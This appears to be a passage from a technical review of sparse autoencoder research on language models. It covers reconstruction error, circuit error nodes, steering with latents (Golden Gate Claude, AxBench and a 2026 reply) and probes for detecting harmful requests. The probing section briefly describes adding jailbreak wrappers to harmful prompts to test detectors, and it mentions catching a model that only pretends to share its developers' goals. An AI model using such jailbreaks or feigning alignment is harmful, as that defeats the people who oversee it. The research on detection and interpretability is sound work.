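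The compute figure can make the missing part seem larger than it is. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so the last small improvements take by far the most compute, and a model trained with a tenth of the compute can still do most of what the full one does. Even so, the comparison shows that the missing part contains much of what distinguishes a very good model from a fairly good one. People on LessWrong made similar conversions for smaller models. One set of SAEs for GPT-2 small kept the model's loss below 3.6, against about 3.3 for the intact model. A commenter recalled that 0.3 was roughly the gap between Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

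### Errors that do more harm than noise

A reconstruction error might matter less if it behaved like random noise, which a network may be able to tolerate. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested this on GPT-2 small with 2 million tokens of text. He replaced each activation with the SAE's copy or with a random point equally far from the original, and compared how much each substitution changed the model's next-token probabilities. He measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart.

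In the residual stream, the SAE's reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, but shortening the originals by the same amount had almost no effect, so length doesn't explain the gap. The gap also remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token, so it doesn't come from errors building up over a passage. Many reconstructions did no more harm than a typical random point, while others did far more. Gurnee found no correlation between how often a token occurs and the size of its gap, although the tokens with the largest average gaps looked rare.

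Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and that reducing the squared error further might not make them more faithful to the model. He also gave several reasons why the result might be less striking than it looked, the first being that the comparison with random errors may be uneven. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but the model uses only 500 of them. On average, half of a random error's squared length falls in dimensions the model doesn't use, while an SAE trained on real activations makes its errors mostly in the dimensions the model uses. Because the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, this alone would make the SAE's error look twice as harmful as a random error of the same size.

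Some commenters under Gurnee's post took the result as mild evidence *for* SAEs. One argued that a network storing many features in superposition must be able to ignore small amounts of interference. Random noise is nearly perpendicular to every direction the later layers read, so the network would mostly filter it out. If an SAE found the right directions but got their strengths slightly wrong, all its error would lie in a few directions that matter. Gurnee liked the argument but thought the full explanation was more complicated, since the argument seemed to imply that the SAE's error would nearly always be worse than random, and often it wasn't. Another commenter suggested that the SAE lacked some features, and Gurnee thought something like this was probably happening. A third thought it more likely that the comparison was somehow unfair than that SAEs were fundamentally broken.

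Lee and Heimersheim (2024) largely confirmed that guess in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction. Lee and Heimersheim generated random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the error. They also tried the difference between two real activations. Both choices avoided a problem with an earlier attempt by Heimersheim, which had moved from the activation under study towards another one. Doing that partly erases the original activation and so does extra damage.

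Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the gap Gurnee found when they used his baseline. With their new baselines, random errors generally did about as much harm as the SAE's errors, and nearly the same amount in layer 6. The match was worse in some other layers, and they could not explain why. The new baselines remove most of the reason to call the SAE's errors pathological, though the errors still do harm. The results suggest that losing what an SAE leaves out affects GPT-2 about as much as losing an equally large piece of ordinary activation.

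One could try to avoid the problem by training an SAE to preserve the model's output directly. Such "end-to-end" SAEs keep the KL divergence low, even though their reconstructions are often far from the original activations. Lee and Heimersheim suspected that these SAEs do this by using parts of activation space that the model normally leaves empty. An end-to-end SAE could therefore score well on the second measure without describing the model's actual activations.

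### Dark matter

If the errors were only a matter of size, enough latents would eventually remove them. Gao and colleagues found a reason to doubt this when they fitted a formula to the errors of many SAEs on GPT-4. The fit was much better with a term that does not shrink as the number of latents grows:

$$\text{floor} = e^{-1.32}\, k^{-0.085}$$

where *k* is the number of active latents. For *k* = 32 the floor is about 0.20, so an SAE of any width would leave a fifth of the variance unexplained. For *k* = 128 it is about 0.18. This is an extrapolation from SAEs of finite size, and Gao and colleagues could only suggest causes, such as unstructured noise in the activations.

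In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Logan Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error, meaning the part of each activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. (Lewis Smith, who wrote about the strong feature hypothesis, is a different person.) They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B and about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear rules on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest, to see how much of the error the rules could predict from the original activation.

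A linear rule predicted the size of the error very well, explaining 80% to 95% of the variance in its squared length in most layers, though it did worse in the first and last few. The full error vector, which includes the direction, was harder to predict. The share of variance explained ranged from 15% to 72% and was often about half. Large and small SAEs also did poorly on the same tokens, so multiplying a small SAE's error by a constant predicted a larger SAE's error well.

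A linear rule can predict the errors caused by some faults but not others, so whether it works helps identify the fault. Suppose a concept appears with strengths 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the SAE has no latent for it. The errors are then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a linear rule can predict them from the activation. Now suppose the SAE has a latent for the concept, but it fires only above a threshold of 0.5 and then reproduces the strength correctly. The errors are then 0.2, 0.4 and 0, which no linear rule fits.

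Engels and colleagues propose that the error is a sum of three parts:

- concepts that the SAE hasn't learned yet;
- dense structure, meaning anything in the activations that is not a sparse sum of directions;
- "introduced" error, which the SAE creates by getting the directions or strengths of its own latents wrong.

They suggest that the linearly predictable error contains mostly unlearned concepts and dense structure, and that the SAE itself introduces most of the rest. To test this, they treated an SAE's output as if it were a real activation, added known amounts of noise to imitate both dense structure and the error an SAE introduces, and tried to recover those amounts. The estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method didn't work as expected on activations built from random directions, so it depends on the directions having realistic structure.

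In the middle layers of both Gemma models, with L0 held fixed, wider SAEs had less linearly predictable error, but their nonlinear error stayed at about the same fraction of the variance. In the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, nonlinear error fell somewhat as width increased, though there were fewer SAEs to compare. Allowing more active latents also reduced nonlinear error.

The nonlinear part also affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. They then trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of that part's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. These differences are in the direction their account predicts, but they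 are smaller than one might expect if one part consisted largely of unlearned concepts and the other contained hardly any.

They also tried to reduce the nonlinear error by keeping an SAE's directions and using a slower, more careful procedure to choose which latents are active on each token. This lowered the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. The result counts against the simplest version of introduced error, in which the directions are fine but the encoder picks the wrong latents.

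### Error nodes in a circuit

Researchers who trace a computation through latents have to account for what the SAE fails to reconstruct. In 2024, Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, a method that treats each latent as a node in a graph of the model's computation and adds a node at each site for the SAE's reconstruction error. It then estimates how much each node affects a chosen output and keeps only the important ones. Attribution graphs later used error nodes in a similar way.

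One of their tasks was subject-verb agreement. After "The girls that the assistants hate", the model has to prefer a plural verb to a singular one. If *m* is the difference between the scores the model gives to the two verbs, the faithfulness of a circuit is

$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

*m*(circuit) is measured with every node outside the circuit replaced by its average value, and *m*(empty) with every node replaced this way. If the full model scores the right verb 5 points above the wrong one and the empty circuit scores them equally, a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.21 scores the right verb about 1 point higher.

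According to Shi and colleagues, the circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted had low faithfulness. Larger circuits did much better. In Pythia 70M, about 100 latents explained most of the behaviour, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. The low faithfulness therefore partly reflects how many nodes people were willing to label. But removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so even a good circuit relied on nodes that nobody had interpreted.

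Participants in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, investigated what these nodes do, using the same kind of sentence in Gemma 2 2B, and posted their results on the Alignment Forum in 2025. They found that average faithfulness could be misleading, because the formula divides by a number close to zero when the model gives the candidate verbs similar probabilities. After they removed such sentences, the average for a circuit of about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining sentences and failed almost completely on the rest.

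They then proposed that the error nodes contain partly computed features. A model might compute a feature over several layers, and an SAE trained on one layer might not recognize the feature until it was complete. If so, restoring the finished latents should undo most of the harm from removing the errors. To test this, the researchers replaced the errors at the last token with their averages in all but the final two layers, which reduced faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring the most important latent in layer 18, which represented a plural subject, had no effect. Restoring 25 latents in that layer brought faithfulness to about 0.6, and restoring as few as three latents from layers 16 to 21 fully reversed the drop.

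So in this task the errors seem to matter mainly through their effect on a few later latents. This doesn't show what the errors contain, because restoring those latents would make up for the loss of anything that led to them. The researchers acknowledged that the errors might instead hold ordinary features that the SAEs had missed, or redundant versions of features the SAEs had found. They also trained probes on the errors to look for combinations of simpler features, but the results were inconclusive. A commenter asked whether the effect came from the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. If it came only from the nonlinear part, the error nodes might matter simply because they cancel mistakes introduced by the SAE.

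### Rare concepts or inexpressible structure

The simplest explanation is that the remainder consists of rare concepts, which larger SAEs will capture. Anthropic's results on Claude 3 Sonnet support this, since whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often it occurred in the training text. The linearly predictable error also shrinks as SAEs grow, as expected if they are gradually learning the concepts it contains. Gao and colleagues found that larger SAEs generally did better on their other measures too, including how well single latents matched known concepts.

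On the rival reading, some of the remainder is structure that no sparse sum of directions can express well, however many directions there are. This fits the floor in Gao and colleagues' formula, the flat nonlinear error in Gemma, and the finding that large and small SAEs struggle on the same tokens. If wider SAEs were mainly filling in missing concepts, their errors should drop sharply on the tokens where those concepts occur and stay the same elsewhere. Researchers have also found specific structures of this kind. Engels and other colleagues had reported circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama, and Csordás and colleagues had found features in small recurrent networks that don't lie in any linear subspace.

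Neither reading explains some results from a model trained on chess games, where researchers know what the network ought to represent. Linear probes could read the tested properties of the board almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98. Shi and colleagues report that the best SAEs scored only 0.48 when a single latent had to identify each property, and 0.85 when several latents could help to reconstruct the board. The positions of chess pieces are not rare, and the probe results show that they can be read linearly. The SAE's reconstruction may still contain the information, spread over many latents, but the training objective did not produce separate latents for it. This points to a fault in how SAEs learn, which more latents or a richer theory of features would not necessarily fix.

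A smaller error would not prove that an SAE had learned the true directions either, as the synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues showed. Shi and colleagues describe another 2026 benchmark, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, that suggests one reason. In it, SAEs that chose their active latents by a greedy search used the overlap between the true directions to improve their reconstruction without learning those directions.

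As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that rare concepts account for part of the error but probably not all of it. It is much less clear how much of the rest comes from structure an SAE can't express and how much from mistakes it makes, because the estimates depend on the model of activations that Engels and colleagues assumed. Rare concepts that an SAE hasn't learned are a reason to train larger SAEs. For the error that doesn't shrink as SAEs get larger, Engels and colleagues suggest changing the design, for instance by adding a small dense channel alongside the sparse latents or replacing the sparsity penalty.

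## Steering a model with latents: Golden Gate Claude and the AxBench dispute

Researchers can steer a model with an SAE even if the SAE reconstructs activations poorly. They compute the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, change one latent, and add the missing part back. If latent *i* has activation $h_i$ and direction $d_i$, and they fix its activation at α, the model continues with

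$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + (\alpha - h_i)\,d_i$$

The other latents and the reconstruction error cancel out, so on a token where the latent was inactive, the procedure just adds α times one direction to the original activation. Steering therefore avoids the problem of completeness.

### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024 Anthropic put a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet online for a day. One latent in its largest SAE fired on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, and Anthropic held this latent at a high value throughout each conversation. In the accompanying paper, Templeton and colleagues had set the latent to ten times its highest observed activation, after which the model claimed to be the bridge. The public version suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll when users asked how to spend ten dollars, and it wrote about a car that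 longed to cross the bridge when they asked for a love story.

This persuaded people because they could predict what would happen from the label, then check the prediction without knowing what an activation is. Anthropic also stressed in its announcement that it had neither instructed the model to play a part nor trained it further. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who works on rival methods, later called the demonstration the moment the field committed itself to SAEs.

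But Anthropic hadn't compared the result with further training or with a prompt asking the model to pretend to be a bridge. Researchers could also steer models without SAEs. In 2023, Turner and colleagues had done so with directions they found by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another. Templeton and colleagues had tried such directions, but only ones computed from a handful of examples each. The bridge latent was also hand-picked from millions. The demonstration is good evidence that this latent has the effect its label suggests, but little evidence that typical latents do or that SAEs are a good way to control a model.

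### What AxBench measured

In January 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, including Potts, 2025) compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several other methods on the same concepts. It used the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, with SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind had trained. The concepts to find or produce were automatically written labels for these SAEs' latents, published on the website Neuronpedia. The researchers sampled 500 labels for each of two layers in each model.

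One task was detection, in which a method had to score how strongly the concept was present in a passage. The metric was AUROC, the probability that a passage with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

The other task was steering. The model answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to bring the concept into the answer. A language model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*C*), following the instruction (*I*) and being fluent (*F*), and the researchers combined the ratings with a harmonic mean:

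$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the answer scores 0, so mentioning the concept often can't make up for nonsense.

The table gives averages over both models and both layers.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | – | 0.741 |
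| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for Gemma to work the concept into its answers. Difference-in-means takes the average activation on passages with the concept and subtracts the average on passages without it. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 themselves. They also fine-tuned all the weights of the smaller model, which scored 0.676 for steering.

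The SAEs scored poorly at detection largely because of the published labels for their latents. When the researchers instead used labelled passages to find the latent that best detected each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAE usually had a suitable latent that the published labels failed to identify. However, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, almost as high. Choosing latents this way also requires labelled passages, and one of the main attractions of an SAE is that it finds concepts without them.

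Choosing latents this way did not improve steering, and the linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. A direction that detects a concept may not produce it when added to an activation. Haufe and colleagues had explained why in 2014, for models of brain-imaging data. Suppose a concept of strength *c* adds (*c*, 0) to a two-dimensional activation and something irrelevant adds (*n*, *n*). The best detector is the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second number from the first, removing *n* and leaving *c*. Adding this direction to an activation raises the first number, as the concept does, but also lowers the second, which the concept doesn't change. An SAE has separate directions for detecting a concept (the encoder) and for writing it (the decoder), and people steer with the decoder.

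SAEs steered almost as well as difference-in-means, the simplest alternative, but both were far behind prompting. ReFT-r1 shows that a single direction can steer much better if researchers train it for that purpose. Prompting had an advantage in this test because Gemma's developers had trained these models to follow instructions. The prompting score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAE score stayed near 0.165 on both.

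One possible defence of SAEs is that they supply thousands of directions at once, whereas each supervised direction requires its own set of examples. Wu and colleagues, who published AxBench at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, weakened this defence by releasing ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means dictionaries about as large as an SAE's. However, they chose the concepts for these dictionaries from a list of SAE labels.

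### The 2026 reply

If a latent's label is wrong, AxBench records a steering failure even when the latent reliably produces some other concept. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that wrong labels and the choice of latents had made SAEs look worse than they are. They tested this mainly on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and called their paper a partial rebuttal.

To label latents without relying on a language model's description, they used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics. Users of these forums tag their own posts, for example with "baseball". For each post, the researchers measured the share of tokens on which a latent was active, and predicted the tag if the share exceeded a threshold. They scored every pairing of a latent with a tag by a version of the F1 score, which rewards a latent for being active on most posts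 with the tag and few others:

$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

*TP* counts the posts where the latent correctly predicts the tag, *FP* the false alarms and *FN* the misses. The weight *w* depends on π, the share of posts that have the tag, and makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. Jørgensen and Hansen set the constant $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, *w* is then about 10, so one false alarm counts as much as ten misses. This favours latents that are active through much of a post on a topic and rarely elsewhere.

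They then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a low "output score", Arad and colleagues' measure of how well a latent is likely to steer. They kept the 50 best pairs from what remained. For each pair, they tried twenty steering strengths on twenty instructions, using some of the instructions to choose the strength and the others to score it.

With labels from several of the forums, steering roughly matched the score AxBench had reported for LoRA. On the larger model, that score was about 0.6, three to four times what AxBench had reported for SAEs. Latents came close to prompting on the concept rating alone, which suggests that the new labels described the latents' effects well, but prompting still scored higher overall. The reply's title ends with the claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but its text includes the concession that they are "not fully competitive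 with prompting".

The sample answers show how a model can include a concept and still do badly. With an "alcohol" latent turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French but added a warning about drinking too much, and the answer scored 1.5. With a "China" latent turned up, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, and scored 0 for ignoring the question. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" and expect it to be less useful in production than in research. They also found answers that the judge had marked too harshly, including one where a "Spain" latent made the model write a code comment in Spanish and the judge gave no credit for the concept. A small trial with Danish students found no clear evidence that the judge was biased.

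In June 2026 Aryaman Arora and Potts, who co-wrote AxBench, joked about the reply on X. Potts posted a rap there with one verse against SAEs and another against the causal methods he works on, and later published the lyrics with detailed annotations.

### Whether the comparison is like for like

The experiments differ most in how they chose concepts. AxBench fixed a random sample of concepts in advance and measured how well each method could produce them. The reply searched for the latents and tags that matched best, and scored only those. This can show that an SAE contains some latents that steer well, but an average over the best matches is little evidence of how likely an SAE is to be able to produce a concept someone already has in mind.

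The LoRA figure also comes from AxBench and was measured on the original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags, which are mostly simpler than Neuronpedia's labels. They did rerun prompting, which improved with the new tags, and LoRA might have improved too. LoRA was not the best form of fine-tuning in AxBench, either. The experiments also used different layers of the model, though it is unclear which side this favours.

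They also cite steering strength as a difference, saying that AxBench applied one strength to all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept. In the reply, the researchers did test strengths on more instructions. They also set the latent's activation to a fixed value, whereas AxBench added a multiple of the latent's direction, but the two methods are equivalent on tokens where the latent is inactive. A control in the reply also suggests that such details don't explain much of the gain, since 100 random latents evaluated with their original Neuronpedia labels scored broadly in line with AxBench's results.

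The choice of latents seems to matter more. In another test, Jørgensen and Hansen used the old Neuronpedia labels for both their selected latents and a random set, and the selected ones still steered better. This held even when they selected latents only by how well they matched tags, without the output score. They had not expected this, since a latent can track a topic without influencing what the model writes about it.

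The researchers tuned some of the settings by trial and error to improve the concept rating, using one layer and seven of the forums. They kept another layer and four forums out of this tuning, so overfitting is unlikely to explain all of the results. The method may not transfer to other models. When they tried it on Llama 3.1 8B with a different public set of SAEs, they could not steer the model well.

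### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents also steer better, which would let researchers choose an SAE for steering by its interpretability score. They ranked 90 SAEs, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity, first by an automated interpretability score and then by AxBench steering score. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of SAEs, 0 if they agree no more often than chance, and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

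The resulting τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Leaving ties aside, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active latents per token, where τ was 0.54. Among SAEs with 520 or more, τ was slightly negative. The figures for individual sparsity levels are very uncertain because each level had only 15 SAEs.

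To find the latents that steer best, Wang and colleagues then amplified each one and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Choosing latents with large changes improved steering scores by 52.5% on average compared with choosing them by output score. Among the latents chosen this way, the correlation between interpretability and steering performance fell to about zero.

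A weak link between interpretability scores and steering makes sense, because tests by Korznikov and colleagues suggested that the scores depend mainly on the encoder and steering depends mainly on the decoder.

This may be compatible with the Danish result, in which latents that closely tracked a topic also steered well, because Wang and colleagues compared averages for whole SAEs and Jørgensen and Hansen compared latents within one. An SAE with a mediocre average may still contain fifty excellent latents. The papers disagree about sparsity, however. The reply found that SAEs with more active latents steered about as well as very sparse ones, whereas the link between interpretability and steering in the 90 SAEs depended heavily on sparsity.

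### What is left of the original verdict

AxBench's steering score for SAEs now appears to measure random latents with unreliable labels, and it understates what the best latents can do. Other latents also have strong effects that match a good label, so in that sense Golden Gate Claude was probably not a fluke. The broader verdict on SAEs as a steering tool mostly holds, because prompting still beats SAEs in both papers and nobody in this exchange has shown that SAEs beat fine-tuning on the same concepts. The reply's labels also require tagged data, so the fair comparison is with methods that learn from such data directly. The obvious next test would be to run ReFT-r1, difference-in-means and LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags.

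## Google DeepMind's probing experiment and its decision of March 2025

The SAEs that steered poorly in AxBench came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team had said in an earlier progress update that its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. On 26 March 2025, in another update on the Alignment Forum, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAEs had done worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and that the team would explore other directions. Lewis Smith, the first author, had previously questioned the strong feature hypothesis, and Neel Nanda, a co-author, had replicated part of Anthropic's 2023 work.

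### A task that doesn't mention interpretability

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against. Smith and colleagues thought that SAEs found far more structure than chance would produce, but that the latents active on an arbitrary sentence often lacked a clear explanation. They no longer expected current SAEs to find a canonical set of concepts, and weren't sure one exists. Even so, they thought an approximate picture of a model might be enough to debug a strange failure or to find out whether the model was only pretending to share its developers' goals.

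The DeepMind researchers needed a way to tell whether work on SAEs was bringing such uses closer. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something possible that is hard to do without them. They therefore wanted to test SAEs on a task that could be described without mentioning interpretability, and to compare them fairly with well-built baselines. An SAE that came close to the baselines by a clearly different method would be encouraging even if it didn't beat them, and a failure would at least leave a benchmark for later SAEs.

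The researchers chose to train probes that keep working on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning test data that differ in kind from the training data. They expected a linear probe to do better on familiar data, because it is trained directly on the labels, whereas an SAE learns its latents without them. But they expected SAEs to do better on unfamiliar data. A probe on raw activations can weight thousands of numbers, so it can pick up faint patterns that merely happen to accompany the labels in the training set. A sparse probe can use only a few latents (*k* of them). If latents correspond to the concepts the model uses, a sparse probe should select the few relevant ones, which should remain relevant when the data change.

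### Harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

The probes had to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt. A prompt counted as harmful if the user asked for something harmful, whether or not the model would have complied.

The researchers took harmful training prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. For the OOD set, they used harmful requests from AdvBench, internal chat data and a dataset of harmless prompts that look toxic. They made the prompts harder to classify by adding text to some of the harmful ones. Some additions were jailbreaks, which are meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Others were instructions that made the request innocuous but left its words in place, such as asking how many words the text contains. The researchers used four jailbreaks and two harmless instructions in training, and held back two more of each for the OOD set.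 A probe that had only learned to recognize the additions used in training would do badly on that set. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind and 3,850 OOD examples.

The probes used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat-tuned model. To classify a whole prompt, taking each latent's highest value across its tokens generally worked best, but using only the values at the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well. Smith and colleagues suspect that the model gathers information about the request at that marker.

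The researchers also worried that their public SAEs for the chat model might have missed concepts that matter mainly in chat. They had trained those SAEs on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on conversations in which the model replied. They therefore trained new SAEs on chat data alone and also fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both changes helped by similar amounts, and the researchers used the fine-tuned SAEs for most of the experiment because these were quicker to make. Adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

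### The linear probe's near-perfect score

They scored probes by AUROC, as AxBench did for detection. A score of 0.999 means the probe ranks the harmful prompt above the harmless one in 999 of every 1,000 pairs. The table gives the linear probe's scores and how much performance it lost when given only an SAE's reconstruction of the activations.

| | Training data | Held-out data of the same kind | OOD data |
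|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of linear probe on raw activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| Loss with original SAE's reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss with fine-tuned SAE's reconstruction | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Probes that used a single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Fine-tuning on chat data improved them significantly, and in some cases the best latent came close to the linear probe on the out-of-distribution set. Overall, fine-tuning closed about half of the gap between SAE probes and the linear probe.

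The researchers also tried probes with 2 to 50 latents. In their summary, they write that about 20 latents were needed to fit the training set, but in the results section they write that the gap largely closed with 5 or more, though a small gap generally remained. The figures may reflect different standards for a good fit. These sparse probes did almost perfectly on held-out data similar to the training set and distinctly worse on the OOD set. The linear probe's performance hardly dropped on the OOD set, even though it had far more freedom to learn accidental patterns. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite for high-quality SAEs.

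The SAE must be omitting or distorting information relevant to harmful intent, because the table shows a loss even for the probe on its reconstruction. That probe isn't limited to a few latents, so its loss can't come from choosing the wrong ones. If the losses are in AUROC, like the post's other scores, the linear probe falls from about 0.999 to 0.951 on OOD data, so it ranks about one pair of harmful and harmless prompts in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. It loses almost nothing on familiar data, so someone who tested only on such data would miss the problem. Fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of the OOD loss. It may have helped sparse probes mainly by concentrating the relevant information in fewer latents, and only a little by preserving more of it.

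The linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the OOD set, so an SAE probe could have beaten it by at most 0.001. The experiment could show whether SAE probes came close to that score, but not whether they have a real advantage on harder data.

### The same comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a much broader test, published as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Smith and colleagues cited it as parallel work, but the two projects were not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda took part in both.

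They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence logically follows from another, or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran most of the tests on Gemma 2 9B, again at layer 20, and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on raw activations, including logistic regression, the usual form of linear probe.

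When researchers try many methods on many datasets, a method can easily score best by luck. Suppose ten SAE probes all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measured score is off by a random amount, typically 0.02. A researcher who reports only the best of the ten test scores will report about 0.83 on average. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues used a procedure they call the quiver of arrows. They picked the baseline with the best validation score for each dataset and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added the SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the process. The change in the test score is what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available.

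With plenty of clean, balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. (Adding an option can make things worse, because it may win on the validation data by luck.) Kantamneni and colleagues had expected as much, since an SAE discards information and a linear probe with enough data has little need of help. They had hoped that SAEs would do better in four difficult conditions:

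- **Scarce data:** as few as 2 training examples.
- **Imbalance:** positive examples making up anything from 5% to 95% of the data.
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped.
- **Changed data:** eight datasets with altered test examples, such as translated text or cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of the conditions. In the last two, the validation data did not represent the test data well, so the researchers dropped the quiver and compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe often generalized worse on the changed data.

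One of these failures occurred because a latent responded to a phrase in English but not in French. The latent, described as firing on mentions of living rooms, detected sentences containing the phrase "living room" in one dataset with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64. They then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Its label was accurate for English text but omitted this limit. The researchers also asked another language model, OpenAI's o1, to rank eight latents by relevance so that they could drop misleading ones. This raised scores on two of the three datasets they tried, but by only 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the drop from familiar to changed data. Misleading latents therefore seem to explain only a small part of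 the failure.

Newer SAE designs did not clearly help either. The researchers compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant, although the newer designs reconstruct activations better.

### Gains that disappeared

In the forum post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels described how they reached these conclusions. They had wanted SAEs to outperform other methods. Several times they thought they had found an advantage, but each time most or all of it disappeared when they built a stronger baseline or chose between methods more carefully. For instance, SAEs seemed to do better on some datasets with very noisy labels until the researchers stopped choosing methods by their test scores.

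In October 2024, Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed linear probes at detecting biology-related misuse when researchers used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Max-pooling makes sense for latents because a latent's peak shows whether its concept appeared at all, but it makes much less sense for raw activations, whose individual numbers seldom mean anything. Anthropic nevertheless used max-pooled raw activations as its baseline, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that these work poorly.

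They tried max-pooling on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that read only the last token had beaten the baselines 2.2% of the time, and max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time. But this compared a method that sees the whole passage with methods that see one token. They therefore built a baseline that also reads every token:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t w_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}$$

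Here $x_t$ is the activation at token *t*. The learned vector *v* measures the property at each token, as an ordinary linear probe does, and the learned vector *q* determines how much each token counts. Adding this attention probe to the baselines lowered the SAE win rate from 19.6% to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from the choice of baseline. On 60 datasets, that difference is only six or seven wins, so the exact rates are uncertain.

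The test may still have been somewhat unfair to SAEs. The researchers tested every task at layer 20, but a commenter pointed out that a model might represent a concept with a few features at some other layer. A linear probe can make up for this mismatch by combining many weakly related features, which a sparse probe can't do. Someone replied that this did favour the linear probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge in their paper that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

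### Faults in the data

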